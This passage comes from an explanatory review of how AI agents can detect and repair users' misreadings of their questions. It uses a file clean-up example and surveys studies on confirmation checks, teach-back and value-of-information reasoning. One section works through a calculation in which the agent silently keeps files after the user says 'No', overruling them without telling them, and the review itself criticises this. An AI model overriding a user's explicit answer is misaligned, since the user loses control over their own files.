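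In one of their simulations, the cause is that a person and a robot interpret the word "goal" differently. The simulated person shows the robot a route across a grid that contains lava and a square called the goal. The person takes "goal" to mean where the route has to end, so they consider only routes that end there, and the best of these crosses some lava. The robot treats the goal as just one feature of the grid. It assumes that the person also considered a route that avoids the lava and rejected it, so it ends up with very inaccurate beliefs about the person's preferences.

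Freedman and colleagues also compared different kinds of mismatch between the person's real options and those the robot assumed. Most did little harm on average, but one was much worse. In this case, the person lacked the best option, which the robot assumed they had, and had other options the robot didn't know about. The average loss was 2.06 on the simulation's scoring scale, compared with 0.23 and about zero for the two most similar kinds of mismatch. A few extreme cases account for much of this average, and the typical loss was still zero. The extreme losses occurred when the person chose the least bad of their options and it happened to be the worst of those the robot assumed they had. The robot then concluded that the person wanted the opposite of what they actually wanted.

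A user who misreads "exclude" can mislead the agent in the same way. They choose "No" to keep their projects, but as the agent meant the question, "No" is the worse answer for keeping them.

Freedman and colleagues point out that a mismatch is easy to detect if the person chooses something the robot thought was impossible. If an agent asks "Keep your version or the server's?" and the user replies "Mine, with the server's dates", the agent can tell that its two options weren't enough. "No" doesn't reveal a mismatch, because the user and the agent both count it as an option and disagree only about what it does. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could confirm with the person which options they had in mind.

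### Random and systematic errors

Researchers who infer preferences from choices often treat mistakes as random. A common version of this approach assumes that people usually choose what they prefer and make fewer mistakes when they care more about the outcome. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) uses a random-error model to estimate, from someone's choices between pairs of lotteries, how they value risky prospects.

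Whether errors are random matters only if the agent repeats the question. If 10% of users give the wrong answer, the chance that a user who says "No" once wants to keep the projects is 31% either way. If errors are random, a user is unlikely to make the same one twice, so a second "No" reduces the chance to under 5%, and a third to about 0.5%. If the errors instead come from users who misread "exclude" and will keep misreading it, the chance should stay at 31%, and an agent that assumes random errors will grow more confident with each repetition without learning anything.

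The random-error model also goes wrong when more is at stake. Under the standard formula, users who make mistakes 10% of the time with an ordinary archive will make them only about 1% of the time with one they care about twice as much. After a "No", the chance that the user wants to keep the projects would again be less than 5%. People may read more carefully when they have more to lose, but someone who still takes "exclude" to mean "clear out" will say "No" more firmly if the archive is precious.

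*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) describes an alternative that allows up to a set share of a person's answers to be wrong, without specifying which or requiring the errors to be random. This protects against misreadings if they are few, but one misunderstood word that appears in many questions could easily push the share of wrong answers past the limit.

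Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, and had a program infer their preferences from their behaviour. When the program assumed that their errors were random, its results could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and relied on its starting assumptions. When it modelled the right type of bias but not its exact strength, it could still do better than when it assumed random errors.

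With an accurate model of the bias, the program sometimes learned more from biased people than from perfectly rational ones. The clean-up question shows why biased answers can still be informative. If every user took "exclude" to mean "clear out", the agent could swap "yes" and "no". The worst case is a word that half of users reverse, because the agent would then learn nothing from a "No", and the chance that the user wants to keep the projects would stay at the original 80%.

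The model of the person doesn't have to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, the error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. An agent that estimates the misreading rate at 8% when it is 10% will therefore do nearly as well as one with the exact figure. It is a bigger mistake to assume that errors are independent when they all come from the same word.

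### Using several answers together

A persistent misreading can also be easier to detect, because it affects more than one answer. Suppose the agent also asks "Should I exclude the log files?" and the user says "Yes", although 80% of users want their log files deleted. Taken alone, this answer has a 31% chance of being a misreading, the same as the "No" about the archive. If the user read "exclude" the same way both times, and their wishes about the logs and the archive are unrelated, the two answers together raise the chance of a misreading to 64%. An agent that assumed random errors would evaluate each answer separately and leave both at 31%.

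The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about what the user wants, based on how someone with each possible wish would probably answer. Because reliable probabilities may not be available, a language model proposes the possible wishes and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The assistant doesn't separately track how the user read a question, but the same method could score combinations of a wish and a reading, such as "wants to keep the projects and takes 'exclude' to mean 'clear out'".

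*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a system called Loci that comes closer to doing this. Loci is designed to find the assistant's own misinterpretations after a conversation has failed. The researchers tested it on a version of Twenty Questions, in which an assistant tries to identify something by asking yes/no questions. They simulated a misinterpretation by taking a truthful answer to one question and applying it to another. The same mismatch occurs when a user misreads a question and truthfully answers the one they thought they were asked.

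When the assistant makes a wrong guess, Loci goes through everything the user might have had in mind. Each possibility implies that certain earlier answers were misinterpreted. For example, if the target is a penguin, the assistant misinterpreted the answer that led it to rule out birds. Loci weighs these possibilities to calculate how likely it is that each answer was misinterpreted. When half of the answers were wrong on average, the one Loci ranked as most suspicious was wrong in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative method.

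Morosini and colleagues introduced the errors independently of one another, so the test doesn't show how well Loci would handle a user who repeatedly misreads the same word. Loci also starts searching only after something has visibly gone wrong, which would be too late if the agent had already erased the user's archive.

### When the guesses outweigh the answer

One objection is that the starting figures are guesses, and they could lead an agent to override what people tell it. Suppose 95% of users want to keep their projects and 10% misread the question. Out of 1,000 users, 140 will say "No". Of these, 95 misread the question and 45 want their projects deleted. An agent that acts on the more likely explanation would keep the projects every time, so the 45 users who understood the question and answered it correctly would have no way to get their projects deleted.

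*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a similar conflict by comparing a robot that always obeys with one that infers a person's preferences from their orders and acts on those. If the robot's model of the person is right, inferring preferences does at least as well on average as obeying, and better if the person makes mistakes. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can do worse than if it had obeyed. An agent might not know, for instance, that the user has promised a client to erase an old project. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience while such models remain unreliable.

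But obeying a misread "No" means deleting projects that the user wants to keep, so simple obedience isn't safe either. A better response to the objection is to use the calculation only to decide when to check. If the chance of a misreading is 31% or 68%, the agent should ask again in different words before deleting anything, and then follow the user's reply. If the starting figures are too high, the agent will ask some unnecessary questions, but it won't overrule the user.

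The tests of Loci give some support for checking suspicious answers with the user. In the Twenty Questions games with simulated errors, the assistant needed 30.2 more turns on average to recover from a wrong guess when it discarded suspicious answers without asking. It needed 12.0 when it checked them with the user, and 10.0 when it discarded only the most suspicious ones and checked those it was less sure about. In a harder version with 200 species of bird, the figures were 217, 21.9 and 20.5.

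When a language model wrote the questions and interpreted the answers itself, though, discarding suspicious answers took slightly fewer turns than checking them. Discarding also did better than the mixed approach in tests based on conversations about things like hotel bookings. In these tests, discarding a correct answer only meant asking another question or making another wrong guess, which is much less serious than losing an archive.

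Checking also shows whether the starting figures were reasonable. If the agent expects 31% of "No" answers to be misreadings, but checks 200 and finds only ten, it has overestimated how often people misread the question, how many want to keep their projects, or both. Milli and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which the robot begins by obeying every order and records how often it would have done something else. If it would often have disobeyed at first, its model of the person is probably wrong, and it should keep obeying.

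## Checking whether the question was understood

An agent that suspects the user misread its question can check with them before it acts. The wording of the check matters because some checks repeat the word the user misunderstood.

### Seven ways to check one answer

Suppose the disk holds 12 archived projects. The user wants to keep them but takes "exclude" to mean "clear out", and has answered "No". The agent could follow up in any of these ways:

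| Check | What the agent might say | Does it expose the misreading of "exclude"? | What else it catches or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | "Should I exclude the archived projects?" | No, the user says "No" again | Catches slips of the finger, but repeats every misreading |
| Explicit confirmation | "So I shouldn't exclude the archived projects. Is that right?" | No, the user says "Yes" | Catches slips, but repeats any misreading of the words it reuses |
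| Implicit confirmation | "I won't exclude the archived projects. Should I empty the recycle bin too?" | No, the user answers the new question | The same, and the user can more easily overlook it |
| Stating the consequence | "I will delete these 12 projects", then a list and "Go ahead?" | Yes | Also shows whether the user had other projects in mind, but not whether they meant the answer to apply to later clean-ups |
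| Rewording the question | "Do you want to keep the archived projects?" | Yes | Repeats any misreading of "archived projects" |
| Asking the user to restate it | "What do you expect to happen to the archived projects?" | Yes | Can expose almost any misreading if the user answers fully |
| Volunteering a definition | "By 'exclude' I mean leave them on the disk. Is it still no?" | Yes | Helps only with the word it defines |

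Repeating the question is a common remedy for misunderstanding, even though repetition doesn't explain what the question means. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) quotes an instruction from the manual for the WAIS-III, an intelligence test, that examiners should repeat a question if someone seems to have misunderstood it.

Confirmations work well when a system has misheard its user, as in the Italian railway calls described earlier. But a user who has misread "exclude" will find nothing wrong with a confirmation that repeats the word.

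*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) analysed 443 exchanges in which Dutch railway information systems checked what callers had said. When a system explicitly asked callers to confirm a detail it had got wrong, they said "no" or something similar only 57% of the time. Many of the others gave the correct details instead. Treating anything other than a clear "yes" as a sign of trouble would have caught 94% of the mistakes, and 88% of the replies flagged would have been responses to real mistakes. An agent that asks for confirmation before deleting something should also treat any reply other than a clear "yes" as a sign of trouble.

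Implicit confirmations made more work for callers, who had to correct any mistake while dealing with the next question. They still corrected 92% of the mistakes in Krahmer and colleagues' data. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) found that users of a Swedish system that guided pedestrians left 82% of wrong implicit confirmations uncorrected. Part of the gap arises because Krahmer and colleagues had set aside exchanges in which callers accepted a mistake. Skantze's system also tended to echo just a word or two, and users often didn't realise that it was checking anything. Neither study covers misread questions, and Krahmer and colleagues note that their data contained no ambiguous questions from the system.

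A clearly worded check can still fail if the agent doesn't wait for a reply. "I'm deleting these 12 projects now" states the consequence, but it won't help a user who is away from the screen.

Stating the consequence works because it tells the user what will happen without relying on the question's original wording. It can also correct a misconception, for instance by adding "There is no backup". Users are unlikely to read the names of 4,000 temporary files, so the agent could group them by folder and point out any that the user had edited.

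Asking "Did you understand my question?" is not a reliable check, because a user who has confidently misread "exclude" will say yes. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, a study of volunteers and staff in medical research, found that most staff checked people's understanding by asking whether they had any questions. It also reports an objection by Nusbaum and colleagues, who ask how people can judge their own understanding.

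In a method called teach-back, doctors ask patients to explain in their own words what they have just heard. A doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* recalls telling a man with diabetes to "add" metformin to his other drug, glipizide. Three months later his blood sugar was still high. The doctor asked whether he'd had any problems with the metformin, and he said no. The doctor then asked whether he was taking both drugs, and he said, "Oh, I thought you wanted me to stop the other medicine." Teach-back might have caught the misunderstanding on the first day, and so might telling him that he would now be taking two drugs.

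In an emergency department, *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* found incomplete understanding in nearly half of patients after a standard discharge and in a tenth after teach-back. Teach-back added less than two minutes on average, which is reasonable for a patient going home with new instructions but too long for most of the questions an agent asks.

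### Repairing the misunderstanding

If the user has typed "No, I still need them", the agent has enough evidence for a third-position repair, the correction a speaker makes when a reply reveals a misunderstanding. It might say:

"Sorry, my question was unclear. By 'exclude' I meant 'leave out of the clean-up', so 'no' would have meant deleting the projects. I haven't deleted anything. Shall I keep all 12?"

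With this message, the agent tells the user which word caused the trouble, what it meant by that word, and what has happened to the files so far. It also asks the question again in words the user is unlikely to misread. "You answered no. Please confirm" would do none of this. If the agent had already deleted the projects, it should say so first, since the user may still be able to recover them. It should also stop using "exclude".

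Schober and colleagues give a real example of such a repair. An interviewer asked whether someone called Chris had done any work for pay, and wrongly explained that "pay" meant money. The respondent said that Chris got no paychecks but that her tuition fees were reduced. The interviewer then explained that college assistantships counted, "so that would be yes then", and the respondent agreed. The interviewer could correct the misunderstanding only because the respondent had described Chris's circumstances instead of just saying "no", which the interviewer would have recorded as the answer.

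### Five ways of interviewing

The best evidence on volunteering a definition comes from the same experiment. Fifty-five professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned 109 paid respondents in a laboratory and asked them 12 government survey questions about jobs, housing and purchases. Respondents answered from fictional floor plans, job descriptions and receipts that the interviewers couldn't see.

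Each respondent had six straightforward cases and six complicated ones. One question asked whether Pat had more than one job. Pat babysat for one family all week in the straightforward version and for different families on different days in the complicated one. The official definition counts both as one job.

One group of interviewers read out the questions and explained nothing. The other four groups could explain what the questions meant, but they differed in when they could do so and whether they had to read out the official definition. The table shows the median length of their interviews, compared with 3.4 minutes for the group that explained nothing:

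| When interviewers could explain | Reading out the definition | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the respondent asked | 7.8 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Also whenever they thought it necessary | 7.6 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Respondents almost always got the straightforward cases right, whichever method the interviewer used. In the complicated cases, accuracy was 27% when the interviewer explained nothing and 87% when the interviewer volunteered explanations in their own words. Accuracy with the other methods fell in between.

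Waiting for people to ask for an explanation wasn't enough. Respondents who could get one asked in only 47% of complicated cases. In some of the other cases, they presumably didn't know they needed one.

The explanation also had to address the right point. In 46 complicated cases, interviewers gave only irrelevant parts of a definition, and 33% of the answers were correct, hardly better than with no explanation. One respondent who asked what "part-time" meant heard a long definition of a job and then said, "Now what was your question again?" Similarly, if a user has misread "exclude", an agent won't help by defining "archived".

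Much of the extra time went on straightforward cases, which didn't need it. When interviewers volunteered explanations in their own words, the two sides together used 722 more words on the complicated cases and 569 more on the straightforward ones than when interviewers explained nothing.

The experiment is an imperfect guide for agents. Half of the cases were complicated by design, so explanations would help less where most people's circumstances are simple. Schober and colleagues also collected data for some groups in 1996 and others in 1998, although the groups with 27% and 87% accuracy both date from 1996.

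In a second study, 11 other interviewers worked as they normally did. They mostly kept to the script, and respondents got 36% of the complicated cases right. When interviewers departed from the script, accuracy in those cases rose to 79%. But the interviewers chose when to do this, so the cases may have differed in other ways.

Schober and colleagues doubt that better wording could replace explanations, because few questions are simpler than "Last week, did you do any work for pay?" and a longer question takes more of every respondent's time. An agent can word its questions more easily than the designers of a national survey can, because it writes for one user and knows what it is about to do. Adding "(leave them on the disk)" to "Should I exclude the archived projects?" takes only five words and may make a later check unnecessary.

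### When a check is worth its cost

The agent should check when the probability of a misreading, multiplied by the cost of the resulting error, is greater than the cost of asking:

P(misreading) × cost of the error > cost of the check

The earlier calculation put the chance that a user who answered the clean-up question with a bare "No" had misread it at 31%. Suppose the bother of answering one more question counts as 1 unit of harm. If the agent is going to erase the projects permanently and a mistake would do 100 units of harm, acting on the "No" has an expected harm of 31, so the agent should check. If it will only move them to a recycle bin and a mistake would do 2 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.62, so the agent should go ahead. At this probability, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would do more than about 3.2 units of harm.

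The AI rarely needs to check a "Yes", because the chance that the user misread the question is only 3% and, at worst, some unwanted files stay on the disk.

The losses from errors and checks are the hardest part to estimate. Skantze measured them in syllables, because the total number spoken best predicted people's satisfaction with the pedestrian guide. A misheard destination wasted about 262 syllables, and a misheard mailbox about 76. On Skantze's figures, explicitly checking the destination takes the fewest syllables on average once the chance of an error exceeds about 3.5%, but for the mailbox the threshold is about 24%. Syllables wouldn't measure the harm of losing an archive, and Skantze had not yet tested whether a system that followed these thresholds would do better.

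The rule so far assumes that a check always reveals the truth. If a check exposes only some misreadings, the agent should multiply the left-hand side by the share it exposes. Repeating the question exposes none, so by this rule it is never worth doing. If implicit confirmations of a misreading failed as often as Skantze's did, they would expose 18% of misreadings and reduce the expected loss of erasing the projects from 31 to about 25. A reworded question that 2% of users misread would reduce it to 0.62.

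A check can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a speech recognition system that correctly transcribed "there something like that" but asked the speaker to repeat it. The reply was "There's something like that", and the system changed its transcript to match. Similarly, a user who correctly asked for the deletion might misread the follow-up question and end up keeping the projects.

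*CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns assistants that remember users' preferences, gives a general form of the rule for cases in which every mistake is equally bad. Asking is worthwhile if the burden of asking plus the chance of a wrong reply is less than the chance of being wrong without asking. The proof assumes that replies are wrong equally often whatever the truth is. Repeating a question breaks this assumption, because everyone who misread it the first time replies wrongly again and everyone else replies correctly. Developers also can't use the theorem to predict how accurate real users' replies will be.

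### Comparing a question with every available action

The simple rule compares checking with carrying out the user's answer, but the agent could also leave the projects alone without asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from decision theory that considers all the options. The value of a question is the expected result of the best action after the reply, minus the expected result of the best action now. The agent asks only if this value outweighs the burden of asking.

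Suppose again that wrongly erasing the projects carries a loss of 100, and keeping projects the user wanted deleted carries a loss of 2. After a "No", keeping them has an expected loss of 0.69 × 2 = 1.38. Asking the reworded question and following the reply has an expected loss of about 1.65, including the losses from asking and from the remaining errors. The agent should therefore keep the projects without asking again.

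This overrules the user without telling them, which the previous section warned against. It looks like the best choice only because the calculation assigns such a small loss to ignoring someone who meant what they said. If that loss is 10, perhaps because the user promised a client to erase the files, keeping the projects has an expected loss of 6.9 and asking has one of about 1.8, so the agent should ask. If the loss really is small, the agent can keep the projects and tell the user.

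Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence was high enough.

A method called REVOIR, published in September 2026 in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also allows for users correcting the assistant after it acts. In its tests on ambiguous questions, it worked in these steps:

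1. A language model proposes and scores five things the user might want, as described earlier.
2. It drafts five questions the assistant could ask.
3. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each possible wish, updates the scores and estimates how good the assistant's next action would then be.
4. It estimates the value of acting now, including what the assistant could learn if the user corrected it.
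5. The assistant asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, after allowing for the user's effort in reading and replying.

In simulated household tasks such as making an omelette, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In the tests with ambiguous questions, REVOIR relied on users' corrections when it could. With a small model and the most generous allowance for long messages, it asked 2.6 questions per conversation when users could correct its answer and 5.6 when its answer was final.

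Relying on users to correct mistakes is sensible when the assistant is answering a question about a film, but dangerous when its action can't be undone or the user won't notice the mistake, which may happen if they misread the assistant's question.

The researchers also tested REVOIR with inattentive simulated users, who had a 20% chance of dismissing each clarifying question with a reply such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's model of the user didn't include such replies, but it still gave the most accurate answers of the methods tested when its answer was final. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR with the smaller of two models scored within 0.004 points of the best method on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked about half as many questions. It still performed well in further tests with the smaller model in which up to 90% of replies were dismissive.

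These results don't show that REVOIR can cope with misreadings, because the simulated users never misread a question and no real users took part in the conversations. The assistant can recognize that "Just go with your best guess" contains no information about the user's wishes. But when a user misreads a question and answers "No", the answer seems very informative and misleads the assistant.

REVOIR is designed on the assumption that users understand its questions, so it may overestimate how much an ambiguous question will reveal. If it also tracked how users read its questions, it would assign no value to repeating "Should I exclude the archived projects?" but some value to asking "Do you want to keep them?"

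### Tiring, patronising or steering the user

Checks take time, and people who see too many may start approving them without reading. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise AI agents. Seven disliked having to check everything at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." The researchers then built a model to choose when an agent should pause for a check. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these pauses to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The agents made mistakes that people had to repair, so the benefit would be smaller with a more reliable agent.

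Checking selectively helps with misread questions too. On the earlier figures, 10 in 100 users misread "exclude", and eight of those ten say "No". An agent that checked everyone would interrupt 100 people to find ten misreadings. If it checked only those who said "No", it would interrupt 26 people and find eight, including everyone at risk of losing projects they wanted to keep.

Asking people to restate something can also sound like a test. The doctor who told the story about metformin worried that with teach-back "we sound condescending". *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends opening with a statement that focuses on good communication, which may reduce stigma for patients. An agent can similarly say "I may have worded that badly". It can often avoid the problem by stating the consequence, because the user then checks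 the agent's plan rather than their own understanding.

The more serious objection is that checks steer people's answers. In one of the ordinary interviews Schober and colleagues recorded, a respondent wasn't sure whether a retired man's gardening counted as a business. The interviewer asked whether he advertised, then suggested that "technically it's not really a business", and the respondent went along with it. An agent that asks "Are you sure you want to permanently delete 12 projects?" may likewise talk someone out of a deletion they wanted. "Should I delete these 12 projects or keep them?" gives both options equal weight.

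It is harder to avoid steering a user who hasn't formed a preference yet. Schober and colleagues studied questions of fact, but they warn that explaining a word like "happiness" in an opinion question could bias the answer. If an agent asks whether a user wants a "modern" website and then defines "modern", the definition may shape what the user wants. The agent could avoid the word by showing two or three designs and asking which is closest to what the user wants, though its choice of designs could also steer the user.

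## How well language models notice differing interpretations

An agent will check an answer only if it notices that the user may have understood the question differently from how the agent meant it. Most research on this ability covers other kinds of misunderstanding. In some studies, a model reads a conversation between two people who have misunderstood each other. In most of the others, the model has misunderstood a person, who then corrects it.

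### Two people with different maps

The HCRC Map Task corpus, published in 1991, contains 128 recorded conversations between pairs of people. One person, the giver, has a map with a route on it and describes the route to the follower, who tries to draw it on a second map. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps don't quite match. Some landmarks are on only one map, some have a different name on each, and one landmark appears twice on every giver's map but only once on the follower's.

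*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) identifies which landmark each person took each mention to refer to. The corpus's original labels couldn't show this because they treated two landmarks with the same name as one. GPT-5 relabelled each mention from the transcripts and maps, recording whether the listener had reacted to the phrase, whether they had understood it, and which landmark, if any, they had linked it to. One of the researchers checked 504 mentions by hand and found no errors in 94.4%.

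GPT-5 labelled 13,077 of the 13,081 mentions. In 72.1% of them, both people had the same landmark in mind. Another 26.0% were unsettled, for instance because the listener couldn't find the landmark or hadn't responded yet. In the remaining 1.8%, each person had a different landmark in mind:

| How the landmark appears on the two maps | Mentions | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| The same on both | 8,333 | 0.2% |
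| In the same place under different names | 914 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 2,878 | 3.2% |
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 12.0% |

Duplicated landmarks caused much more trouble than missing ones, probably because a follower who can't find a landmark will usually say so, but one who finds the wrong landmark has no reason to speak up. The same is true of a user who misreads a question.

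The overall figure of 1.8% amounts to roughly two misunderstood mentions per conversation, since an average conversation contained about 100 mentions. The true number could be higher. Nobody asked the speakers what they had in mind, so GPT-5 had to infer it from what they said and could easily have missed misunderstandings that never affected the conversation. The researchers who drew the maps also wanted to cause confusion, so the figure doesn't measure how often people misunderstand each other in ordinary work.

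One conversation shows how a misunderstanding can persist even after a speaker checks. The giver's map had two landmarks called "vast meadow", and the follower's map had only the upper one. The giver mentioned a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower asked "a vast meadow?", and the giver repeated the name to confirm it, though they were now thinking of different meadows. The difference began to emerge only when the follower said his meadow was just below the blacksmith's. According to the labels, the giver then switched to the upper meadow too, and for a while they agreed. Nearly thirty turns later, the giver mentioned the lower meadow again, and the follower couldn't find it.

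Repeating the name didn't help, just as repeating "exclude" wouldn't help an agent confirm an answer. Describing the location did help, but only with that one mention, and the follower still didn't know there was a second meadow.

GPT-5 also missed a much larger misunderstanding in another conversation, where the giver mistook the end of the route for its start and the two people understood the route differently for nearly half of the conversation. Li and colleagues think GPT-5 missed this partly because it could see both maps. It seems to have overestimated how much each person knew about the other's map, and to have treated contradictions as noise. The giver also relied on directions such as "two inches to your left", while the labels covered only landmarks.

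A second model that reviews the user's "No" could make the same mistake if its input includes what the agent meant by "exclude", which is one more reason to leave that out.

### Smaller models as eavesdroppers

In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (June 2026), the same researchers, Li, Gatt and Poesio, used these labels to test other models. They gave each model part of a conversation with one mention marked and asked whether both people took it to mean the same landmark. The model had to answer yes or no, sometimes with only the transcript and sometimes with one or both maps as well.

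The most detailed analysis covers Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that accepts images. Adding both maps raised its recall on aligned mentions, meaning the share of them it correctly identified, from 0.590 to 0.822, but lowered its recall on non-aligned mentions from 0.677 to 0.518. The maps made the model more likely to predict that the two people understood each other, whether or not they did.

However, "non-aligned" included every mention that was still unsettled, and these outnumbered the real misunderstandings by 3,403 to 239. The results look different when the two are separated:

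| What the model had besides the transcript | Aligned: correct | Unsettled: correct | Misunderstood: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.0% | 69.1% | 47.3% |
| Both maps | 82.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| The giver's map | 87.9% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| The follower's map | 87.2% | 41.9% | 25.5% |
| A written account of how the maps differed | 81.0% | 54.0% | 36.8% |
| Two blank images | 22.0% | 91.3% | 86.6% |

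For real misunderstandings, the small drop with both maps could be due to chance, but the larger drops with a single map are unlikely to be. An agent that knows only what it meant by its own question is a little like a model with only the giver's map, although the agent takes part in the conversation and can ask the user what they meant.

With blank images, the model detected 87% of the misunderstandings, but only because it answered "no" to almost everything. It was also wrong about 78% of the mentions that both people had understood the same way.

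Even with both maps, the model would have been poor at detecting misunderstandings. It correctly flagged about 109 of them but also flagged about 1,680 aligned mentions, or roughly 15 false alarms per misunderstanding caught. Its accuracy was 73.7%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 72.1%.

The written account listed exactly which landmarks appeared twice, yet the model still recognised only 36.8% of the misunderstandings. Information that a phrase could refer to two things was evidently not enough for the model to recognise the rest.

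The model's confidence was a poor indicator of its mistakes. With both maps, it was 91% confident on average. The typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 9 percentage points on aligned mentions but 40 points on non-aligned ones. The model also became more likely to answer "yes" the more often the two people had mentioned a landmark. That is often reasonable, since people settle on a meaning over time, but it would be a mistake with a user who has misread the same word in five questions.

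The other four models didn't all do this. Qwen3-VL-4B became less likely to answer "yes" when it had the maps, and Gemma-3-12B rarely answered "yes" at all. All five models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the results don't show how a leading model would do. The study also treated GPT-5's labels as the correct answers, and some of those labels may be wrong.

### Misunderstandings that leave no trace in the transcript

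Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, also tested whether models notice when two people misunderstand each other, but used larger models. In their example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some software, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version of Torch that the client still uses, but the engineer spends a week learning its modern successor, PyTorch.

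The researchers had GPT-5.4 invent pairs of colleagues with differing assumptions and write conversations in which the differences never came up. They then tested nine models on 300 of these conversations in two ways. In the first, the model read the conversation and listed any hidden disagreements. In the second, it wrote multiple-choice questions for the two colleagues. Another model played the colleagues and answered for each of them separately. When their answers differed, GPT-5.4 judged whether the question had exposed a real disagreement.

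The scores below, out of 100, combine the share of planted disagreements a model found with the share of its suggestions that were right. In the last column, the model also had each colleague's private goals, assumptions and thoughts when it wrote its questions.

| Model | Listing disagreements | Writing questions | Writing questions with private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
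| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 76.4 |

All nine models did better when they wrote questions than when they listed disagreements. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted disagreements by writing questions and 36% by listing them. Access to private information helped much more. The small Qwen model with that information easily beat GPT-5.4 with only the conversation.

Liu et al. conclude that the models mainly lacked information, not the ability to reason about it. That is plausible, but the private information nearly revealed the answers because it included the assumptions on which the colleagues differed. Newer models may be better at guessing what people in particular jobs tend to assume.

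Only 24% of the planted disagreements were about the meaning of a term, such as "Torch" or "exclude". The rest were about things like a task's scope or what counted as success. Programs that only looked for ambiguous words did much worse than models that wrote questions.

An agent already knows one side's private information, which gives it an advantage over a model reading someone else's conversation. To check for a misunderstanding, it only needs to ask the user a question such as "After the clean-up, where will the archived projects be?", with "still on the disk" and "deleted" as the options. If the user's choice doesn't match the agent's plan, one of them has misunderstood. This question is a multiple-choice form of the teach-back method, and it avoids the word "exclude".

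The method also worked in 18 real meetings with 43 participants. Three models wrote questions about each meeting. The participants answered them separately, then judged whether any differences in their answers were real disagreements they hadn't discussed. GPT-5.4 found 1.89 such disagreements per meeting, and a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained for the task found 2.89. Some of these may not have been misunderstandings, though, because people who had never thought about an issue could have formed their views only when they saw the question.

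Sharing private information also reduced misunderstandings between models. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models negotiated over shared resources that each needed for its own projects. For one pair, another model judged that the two had mistaken beliefs about each other's situation in 37.5% of rounds. When both could see all the projects from the start, this fell to 1.0%. But they abandoned agreements almost as often, in 13.8% of rounds compared with 14.8% before. This suggests that an agent can fail to act on what it knows about the user even when it has understood them correctly.

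### When the user corrects the model

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* cites a survey of twelve languages in which someone started to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In conversations with language models, the user usually has to correct the model.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often users and models tried to clear something up in real chats with OpenAI models. Users did so in 6% of their messages, and the models in 2% of theirs. People who played the assistant in a separate set of conversations also did so only 2% of the time, but those conversations were about tasks like making bookings, which may call for less clarification.

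Misunderstandings tended to come one after another. In one set of chats, 12% of opening messages were attempts to fix a problem, and after such a message, the user's next one had a 30% chance of being another attempt. An agent could therefore treat one correction from a user as a reason to recheck the user's other recent answers.

Rifts is a benchmark built from 1,740 real opening messages. The model should respond to each by asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question or simply answering, depending on what the user was likely to need. Models scored 23% on average, while choosing at random would score 33%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Rifts tests only whether a model asks a question, not whether it notices that the user has misread the question.

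When a user points out a misunderstanding, the model still has to use the correction. Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024), in *Repairs in a Block World*, tested this with 795 short conversations in which people told a simulated robot which block to move and where to put it. The robot got some instructions wrong by design, and people corrected it with third-position repairs that often made sense only given its mistake, such as telling it to take the block on the right.

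The researchers then showed these conversations to models and to other people:

| | Right block after the first instruction | Right block after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA, trained on the task | 16% | 60% |

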